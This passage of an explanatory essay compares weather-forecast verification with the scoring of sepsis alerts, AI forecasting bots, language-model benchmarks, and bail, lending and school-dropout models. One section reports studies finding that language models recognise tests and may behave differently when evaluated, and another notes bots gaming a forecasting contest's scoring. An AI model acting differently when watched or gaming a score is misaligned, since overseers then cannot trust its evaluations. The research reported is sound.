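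- **Defining the event.** The same scores from the same hospitals had an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers applied.
- **Leaving cases out.** Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the probability of detection there is 42% rather than 60%.

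The hardest choice is how to count predictions. The usual method takes one score per patient, the highest before sepsis set in. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared this with scoring every hourly prediction, using a silent run of version 2 at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per hourly prediction.

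The per-patient method uses each patient's outcome to choose which prediction to evaluate. For a patient with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For a patient without sepsis, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, which is usually short. This resembles the selection that made the extremist look good in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. Hour by hour, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one, a false alarm ratio of 96%, compared with a goal of 71% for tornado warnings. When the researchers muted further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, an early false alarm could suppress a later true one, and the AUC fell to 0.53.

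Tufts used the untuned version, so a tuned one would probably do better. The hourly method also has arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour window. An operator should choose the definition, the population and the unit of counting before the trial starts, then report the results both ways.

### Where the routine already works

Electricity grid operators already follow most of these practices. They forecast the next day's demand to plan which power stations will run, and they learn the true figure a day later. A 2013 EU regulation makes them publish the day-ahead forecast and then the actual demand, so anyone can score them. The natural baseline is the demand at the same hour a week earlier. Suppose a country uses 50 gigawatts, and the baseline is off by 2.5 gigawatts on average while the operator's model is off by 1. The model is 98% accurate, but the baseline is already 95% accurate. The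 model's skill, which is its 60% reduction in error relative to the baseline, is a better measure of what it adds.

Online forecasting tournaments come close to the hurricane center's standards of comparison, and they now compare language models with people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest between AI bots and ten professional forecasters chosen for their records on the site. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the method. Both sides answer the same questions about future events, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chooses its ten-bot team by results on other questions, so that bots aren't picked for lucky answers on the questions used in the comparison. On some questions with whole-number answers, bots raised their scores without forecasting better by concentrating their probability on whole numbers, so Metaculus changed how it scores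 those questions.

When a question turns out "yes", the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals', so a score of zero means both gave the same probability.

| Season | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
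| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots in effect gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was 0.3%, a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that people still took the top four individual places, but the professionals took only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

### Skill in place of raw accuracy

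The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a larger live test with 500 questions in each round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from data such as share prices. AI systems are compared with a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. *ForecastBench* (2024) adopted the Brier score because it rewards truthful reporting. In an early comparison the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081 (Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*). By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

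For the market questions, however, the benchmark shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. A market price is already a probability, so anyone can score well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score that copying would earn, on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100.

| Forecast on market questions | Score, August 2026 |
|---|---|
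| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The benchmark's own models did much better when they were shown the market price, but they would have done better still by repeating it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests, a problem that also arises with the thousand cells of a weather model's scorecard. That correction is strict for Cassi and the superforecasters, because other people had singled them out beforehand, and both beat the market in an ordinary significance test.

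Dominus's test is a little hard on the entries because it scores them against the market price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news than the price the entrants saw. The institute uses the newer price because entrants with search tools can look it up. The National Hurricane Center, by contrast, compares forecasters only with model runs they could have used.

Raw scores also shift as new questions are added. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, yet their published score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, because the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is and newer questions were harder. Their lead over the market on the questions they answered stayed the same. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that continually improving AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest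 because it sells superforecasts, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

The Metaculus contest does not have this flaw and gives the same answer, so the finding that the AI systems match top forecasters on ordinary questions looks solid. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) names conditional questions as an open challenge, such as how an election result would change the odds of a market crash. These are also much harder to verify, because once one party wins, nobody learns what would have happened if the other had won.

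### Scoring people's overrides

The superforecasters' market answers also record human edits to guidance, since they saw the market price and could keep it or change it. On the 57 market questions from that round that have been settled, the market's Brier score was 0.100 and theirs was 0.083, so their changes improved the score by 17%, though the sample is small. Most of the AI entries' departures from the market made the forecasts worse, as the Northern Territory forecasters' edits did.

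A hospital could do the same by logging each alert that staff dismiss, with the time, and checking later which of those patients had sepsis. It would also need to record the cases that staff caught without an alert. None of the sepsis studies above scored dismissals, so they don't show whether doctors who overrule the model are usually right.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models mark each answer right or wrong instead of scoring probabilities, and they count "I don't know" as wrong. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rewards confident guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and identifies well-known science, mathematics and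 programming tests that are graded this way.

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test state a confidence target t in its instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). Someone with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. Take two models on 100 questions. One answers everything and gets 60 right. The other gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and admits doubt on 30. Under ordinary grading the first wins, 60 to 55. With a target of 75%, each wrong answer costs 3 points, and the second wins by 10 to −60.

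The proposal is to put these targets in the established tests, including SWE-bench, in which models fix software bugs, rather than in special tests for made-up answers. That makes sense, since developers compete on the established tests. A stated target is still a coarser tool than a weather service's scoring, because it tests one threshold, while a probability scored by the Brier score serves users at every threshold. A weather forecaster can also say "I don't know" by forecasting the long-term average, which earns zero skill.

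Training can create the same incentive. TruthRL, a training method that Wei and colleagues presented in 2026, gives different rewards for right answers, wrong answers and admissions of doubt. In its developers' tests, it cut made-up answers by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The size of the penalty matters here too. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the model learns to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, which is too low a threshold for a question about a drug dose.

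### Scores for learning, not for rating staff

The National Weather Service's rule against rating forecasters by their scores suits hospitals too, because doctors treat different patients. In a study of another sepsis alert, patients whose care team confirmed the alert within three hours had 18.7% lower mortality than the rest, after statistical adjustment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a review, judged the comparison at serious risk of bias, because staff probably respond faster when patients are obviously ill and when shifts are well staffed. Ranking doctors by response time would ignore the same differences in patients and staffing.

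A hospital can learn whether an alert improves care by randomizing who gets it. In a trial in Thailand that did this, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care (*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025)).

American hospitals have a legal model for keeping such records separate from discipline. Under a 2005 federal law, reports hospitals prepare for outside patient safety organizations are confidential, and state disciplinary boards generally can't use them as evidence. An operator could treat data on dismissed alerts the same way, showing each clinician their own results and the review team only the ward's totals.

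### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyze data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, delayed the start of this requirement. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the duties for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers start on August 2, 2028. Which date applies to a hospital alert depends on how the law classifies it. Systems already on the market before their date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

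Even when fully in force, the duty falls well short of what weather services do. The provider writes its own monitoring plan and chooses the measures. The Act does not require the provider to beat a baseline or publish its scores. Providers and users need to keep the system's automatic logs for only six months, whereas the National Hurricane Center can still rescore storms from decades ago.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is at an earlier stage. From September 30 to December 1, 2025, it took public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect changes over time (Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025)). Its questions covered metrics, data sources and what should trigger a response, all of which a weather service's verification rules already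 specify. The request did not require anyone to measure performance, and most of the public scores for Epic's model come from hospital researchers who chose to test it.

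## Where do the practices break down outside weather?

Once clinicians can see a model's alerts, they treat the patients it flags, and the treatment changes the outcomes the hospital would use to score the model. The silent runs at Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoided this problem by hiding the alerts from clinicians. Hurricane forecasters don't face it because their forecasts don't change a storm's track.

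| Condition | Hurricane tracks | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast does not change the event | The storm moves the same way whatever the forecast | Hospital alerts |
| Someone sees the outcome of every case | Satellites follow every storm | Bail, lending, hiring |
| Outcomes come soon, and there are many | Within five days, for hundreds of forecasts a season | School dropout |
| People agree on what the event is | Nearly always | Need for medical care |
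| Those being predicted do not adapt | Storms can't | Welfare eligibility |
| The system behaves the same when checked | Yes | Some language models |
| The checker is independent of the producer | Partly, since the center draws the official track itself | Commercial AI models |

### When the forecast changes the event

Predicting rain doesn't affect whether it rains, but a report that oil will cost $20 more next week can set off buying that pushes the price up even further. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) borrow this example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this effect on outcomes invalidated economic forecasts altogether, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts. In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and three colleagues named such cases performative prediction. The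 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which developers fit a model to data and the model, once in use, changes the data.

Hospitals install alerts to change outcomes, so a good alert makes its own predictions look less accurate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. An alert flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. Staff treat all 200 and prevent 40 of the 60 from deteriorating.

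| | Without treatment | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Precision (share of alerts that were right) | 30% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (probability of detection) | 60% | 33% |
| Critical success index | 25% | 8% |

If the treatment had done nothing, the records would have shown the true 30% and 60%, so the alert scores best when it does not help patients. A manager who looked only at these scores might switch off an alert that had saved 40 people. Retraining the model on the same records would lead it to predict a 10% risk for the flagged patients, and the next version might stop flagging them.

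Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published hospital model. They altered the patient records as if staff had treated more of the flagged patients and some of the treatments had worked. The model's AUC fell as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model never changed. In a second set of simulations, raising the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points made sensitivity look about 40% lower than it was, and precision about 65% lower.

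Their repair is to estimate how many cases the alert prevented and add them back. If that number is E, the example gives

precision = (20 + E) / 200 and sensitivity = (20 + E) / (60 + E).

E is the number of extra patients treated because of the alert, multiplied by the average reduction in risk from treatment. With 200 extra patients and a reduction of 20 percentage points, E is 40 and the formulas return the true 30% and 60%. If the hospital wrongly assumes a reduction of 10 points, it gets 20% and 50%, and if it assumes 30 points, it gets 40% and 67%. The correction therefore depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get from ordinary records because doctors treat the sickest patients first. The method also assumes one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it would not fit a sepsis model that updates its score every 15 minutes.

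A trial in Taiwan shows the distortion. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and warns doctors about patients at high risk of dying. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, and doctors received no warnings about patients in the control group. Within 90 days, 4.3% of the control group and 3.6% of the alert group had died. Among patients the program rated high-risk, 2.4% of the control group died of heart problems, compared with 0.2% of the alert group.

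A hospital with only the alert group's records would find one cardiac death for about every 500 high-risk ratings. The control group had one for about every 42. The size of the difference is very uncertain because there were few cardiac deaths, but the program was the same in both groups.

A randomized control group therefore lets researchers measure both how accurate the model is and whether acting on it helps. Ansari and colleagues accept that withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients gives accurate estimates, but they object that once an alert is part of standard care, patients without it may be at risk. That objection is strong for an alert that has reduced deaths in a trial, but much weaker for the many alerts that nobody has tested.

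In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) followed this sequence at the University Hospital of Zurich with a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI scan. They ran it silently for 13 months, then had staff phone some high-risk patients while others served as controls. In the phone group, 21.9% of patients missed their scan, compared with 22.0% of the controls.

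Among patients staff tried to phone, 18.4% of those who answered missed their scan, compared with 26.7% of those who did not answer. Without a control group, the hospital might have wrongly concluded that the calls cut missed scans by almost a third, because people who answer the phone are probably more reliable anyway. However, the trial had only 274 patients in one group and 460 in the other, so it could not rule out a real drop of about six percentage points.

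Comparing the months before and after a launch is cheaper but can mislead. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes an American hospital group where deaths among high- and medium-risk patients fell significantly after it introduced an alert for deteriorating patients. Deaths also fell among patients the alert did not flag, so staff training or the extra attention to deterioration may explain some or all of the improvement.

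### Forecasts that make themselves true

In the opposite case, acting on a prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, so the record looks better than it should. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. Developers then retrain the model on those deaths, and it predicts a 0% chance for such patients.

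The hospital can't discover the mistake from its own records, because none of these patients received the treatment that might have saved them. The best fix is to predict survival both with and without ECMO, so that doctors can compare the two. Balcarcel and colleagues note that this ideally requires data from randomized trials, which are often unavailable.

House prices are a milder case. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) lists the price estimates of Zillow, an American property website, among the predictions known to affect what they predict. Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 without an estimate, but the site estimates $440,000, so the seller holds out for $425,000 and gets it. The recorded error is $15,000, although the estimate was $40,000 too high.

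Morgenstern's pessimism went too far, because an accurate forecast can exist even when people react to it. In the 1950s three scholars, including Herbert Simon, showed that some forecast will match the outcome it causes as long as the outcome varies smoothly with the forecast. Suppose each patient on a ward has a 60% risk without treatment, treatment prevents two thirds of cases, and doctors treat a share of patients equal to the forecast q. The share who deteriorate is then

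0.6 × (1 − (2/3)q) = 0.6 − 0.4q,

which equals the forecast when q is 0.6/1.4, or 43%. That forecast is perfectly calibrated.

The 43% forecast is also a bad one to issue. If the model predicted 100%, doctors would treat everyone and only 20% would deteriorate. But the Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.80 for the 100% forecast and 0.24 for the 43% forecast, so a proper score rewards the forecast that leads to twice as many patients deteriorating. Perdomo (2025) proves more generally, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, that accurate predictions of social events are always achievable and often undesirable.

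Weather warnings have a mild form of the problem, because if a town evacuates, the deaths that the warning predicted don't happen. Services mostly avoid it by scoring the wind, the tornado or the water level, which evacuation does not change. River forecasts are a partial exception, since a dam operator who empties a reservoir because of a forecast may lower the flood peak. An operator in another field can sometimes avoid the problem by scoring something its own response can't change.

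When it isn't obvious whether predictions change outcomes, an operator can test for it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an algorithm that intervenes on a set number of cases and returns a yes or no answer. That answer may change as people come to trust the predictions, so the operator can repeat the test.

### Outcomes seen for only some cases

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can learn whether the defendant would have missed the court date. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain this problem, which researchers call selective labels. It also arises when a bank refuses a loan or an employer rejects an applicant. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds child welfare, where some outcomes, such as foster care placement, appear only for families an agency decided to investigate.

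Finley's tornado record had similar gaps because some tornadoes went unreported. More observers would have found those tornadoes, but no observer can find out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan the bank never made.

Suppose a bank lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of them, or 5%, default. A new model would have approved 500 of those 600 and another 100 people the bank turned down. Twenty of the 500 defaulted, a rate of 4%. Nobody knows how many of the other 100 would have defaulted, so the model's overall rate could be anywhere from 3.3% (20/600) if all of them would have repaid to 20% (120/600) if none would have. The model beats the bank only if fewer than ten of the 100 would have defaulted.

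The most direct fix is to lend to some rejected applicants at random. If the bank lends to 100 of the 400 it would have refused, about 25 will be people the model would have approved. If five of those 25 default, the estimated default rate for the group is 20%, and the model's overall rate comes to 40/600, or 6.7%, which is worse than the bank's. But with only 25 loans, the group's true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 36%, so the model could still be better. The bank needs to make more of these loans, and it will lose money on some of them. A court could hardly release defendants at random if it considered them dangerous.

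Researchers can sometimes use differences between decision-makers instead. Some courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose each handles 1,000. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 112, or 16%, miss their court date. The lenient judge releases 900, and researchers have an algorithm pick the 200 riskiest of them, whom it would have detained. If 91 of the remaining 700, or 13%, missed court, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. Every outcome in the comparison is on record because both groups of 700 were actually released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that used these differences in leniency to compare algorithms with bail judges.

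This comparison can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the lenient judge would jail. To fill that gap, some researchers assume a bad outcome when several decision-makers consistently reject a case. But this assumes those decision-makers were right, when the algorithm is meant to improve on their judgment.

Estimating the missing outcomes from similar released defendants is also risky. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a judge may see things missing from the algorithm's data. Suppose two defendants have identical files, and the judge released only one because that person's family had come to court. The released defendant's good behavior is then weak evidence of how the other would have behaved. To account for such unseen information, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under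 Unobserved Confounding* (2022) calculates a range for a model's performance instead of one number. A wide range is less satisfying than a score, but in the loan example it would have stopped the bank from trusting the 4%.

### Slow outcomes

Since 2012, Wisconsin has predicted whether each public school student in grades five to eight will finish high school on time. A fifth grader's outcome is known about eight years later. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) was the first large evaluation of the system's long-term effect, published about a decade after the system's launch.

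The scores sorted students well. Nearly 97% of those rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk. To find out whether the ratings helped students, the researchers compared otherwise similar students just above and below the cutoff between categories. A higher risk rating seemed to raise the chance of graduating by 5%, with a confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the system may have had no effect.

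They also tried a simple baseline that ranked students only by facts about their school and district, such as size and budget. It would have picked out a group at least as suitable for extra help. The state could have found this out early by testing the baseline on students who had already left school. When outcomes are slow to arrive, it takes longer to learn how a system affects people, but evaluators can still compare it with a baseline without waiting.

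Shorter-term measures give results sooner, but they don't show whether more students will graduate. In an earlier trial of warning systems like Wisconsin's, about half of 73 schools adopted one. After a year, fewer of their students were chronically absent, but suspensions and low grades had not changed.

Rare outcomes cause the same delay. If an event happens once in 10,000 cases, it takes about 100,000 cases to get ten events to score a model on. Operators can shorten the wait by pooling records, if they all define the event the same way.

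### Disputed events

A US company sold hospitals an algorithm that picked patients for extra care, using past health spending as a measure of illness. A research team led by Ziad Obermeyer audited it on 49,618 patients at an academic hospital. The audit found that the algorithm picked too few Black patients because less money is spent on them than on equally ill white patients, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

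Checking the algorithm's predictions against spending would not have exposed this, because the algorithm could predict spending well and still be wrong about who was ill. The sepsis model's scores also depended on how sepsis was defined, but the choice there was among three clinical standards, while here it was between measuring illness and measuring spending. An operator should score a system against more than one definition of the outcome, including one chosen by someone who has no stake in the result.

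Even an event that sounds simple can be hard to record. McMahon and colleagues counted an MRI scan as missed if the patient canceled with less than two days' notice or didn't show up. Their first program for identifying missed scans in the hospital's booking system matched hand-collected records only 59% of the time. They improved it using 164 hand-checked appointments, and it then matched 99.7% of the time when tested on 165 others. Without the hand check, they would have trained and scored their model on many wrong outcomes.

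### People who adapt

Loan applicants change how they use credit cards to look more creditworthy, and job applicants write résumés to suit the software that screens them. In the 1990s, Colombia used a poverty score to decide which households qualified for welfare programs. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that after local officials received the scoring formula, a suspiciously large number of households scored just on the qualifying side of the cutoff.

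When people change their behavior to change a score, verification still works if the new behavior also changes the outcome being predicted. For example, someone who pays off debts to improve a credit score becomes a safer borrower. But someone who learns which answers lower a poverty score is no poorer than before, and the score now measures knowledge of the formula as well as poverty.

Accuracy measured before people learned the formula is weak evidence of accuracy afterwards. The operator therefore needs outcomes collected independently of the inputs, for example by sending different interviewers to revisit a random sample of households. Keeping the formula secret also helps, but it makes outside checks harder. Weather services can publish a model's code without changing the weather, so they don't face this tradeoff.

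### Systems that recognize a test

Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, with an AUC above 0.7. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a newer model identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor. Yet the newer model mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%, so a model's written output is a poor guide to whether it has recognized a test. Models may behave better under test than in use, or worse if they conclude that a simulated action has no consequences, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. Scoring every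 live prediction, as weather services do, removes the separate test and largely solves this problem for routine predictions with visible outcomes. It does little for rare dangerous behavior, which may not appear in the live record until it does harm. Many of a language model's outputs, such as advice, also have no later observation to compare them with.

### Who holds the evidence

National weather services are mostly public bodies that share their observations, so outsiders can rescore their forecasts. An AI vendor may own both the model and the data, and choose which score to publish. Staff at hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model were in a poor position to notice its faults because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* observes, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge calibration across a population.

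Even good evidence can come from people with a stake in the result. The Taiwanese trial had a control group and went through peer review, and the training code is public. But the model is proprietary, and outsiders need an ethics committee's approval to analyze the patient data. Lin and colleagues disclose that the institution behind the algorithm has licensed it to the computer maker Quanta, and that 13 of the paper's contributors may profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. None of this makes the result wrong, but another hospital should repeat the test on its own patients.

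Wisconsin's system shows that public ownership can make outside evaluation easier. The state's education department gave outside researchers nearly a decade of data and models, and they published findings unflattering to the department.

A company can also improve its accuracy by changing people's behavior. A video platform that predicts what a viewer will watch next also chooses what to show, so it can make its predictions come true. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes firms with this kind of influence as able to steer people toward whatever is more profitable. These firms' verification scores would partly measure that influence.

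Buyers can avoid some of these problems by contract. A hospital can insist on the right to keep every prediction and share the records with outsiders, and on notice of each new version. This works only where the customer has the outcome data, as the hurricane center does for DeepMind's model. The video platform holds the record of what its viewers watched, so only the law could give outsiders access to it.

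Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, the guideline for reporting medical prediction models, does not require developers to report how a model's predictions and the resulting treatments affect its later performance. They want regulators to audit models after launch because approval procedures are designed for products that do not change.

### Weather services fail some conditions too

A defender of the weather services' methods could reply that the services don't meet all these conditions either. Some tornadoes go unseen, extreme floods are rare, and the hurricane center scores its forecasts against a track it draws itself. The services learned despite these problems. Brooks and Correia detected the change in tornado warnings after 2011 from imperfect reports, and Australian forecasters discovered that their edits were making temperature forecasts worse.

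Verification doesn't need perfect conditions. Scattered gaps and errors in the observations add noise, and a service can often estimate how much. Gaps that depend on the forecast itself are more serious. Weather has a few of these, such as when forecasters collect flood reports mainly inside the area they have warned. They can correct that by also phoning people outside the area.

In bail or intensive care, the same correction would mean releasing some defendants the algorithm rates dangerous, or treating some patients it rates hopeless. If no one is willing to do that, outcomes will be missing for the people about whom the algorithm's mistakes matter most, and scoring more years of cases won't supply those outcomes.
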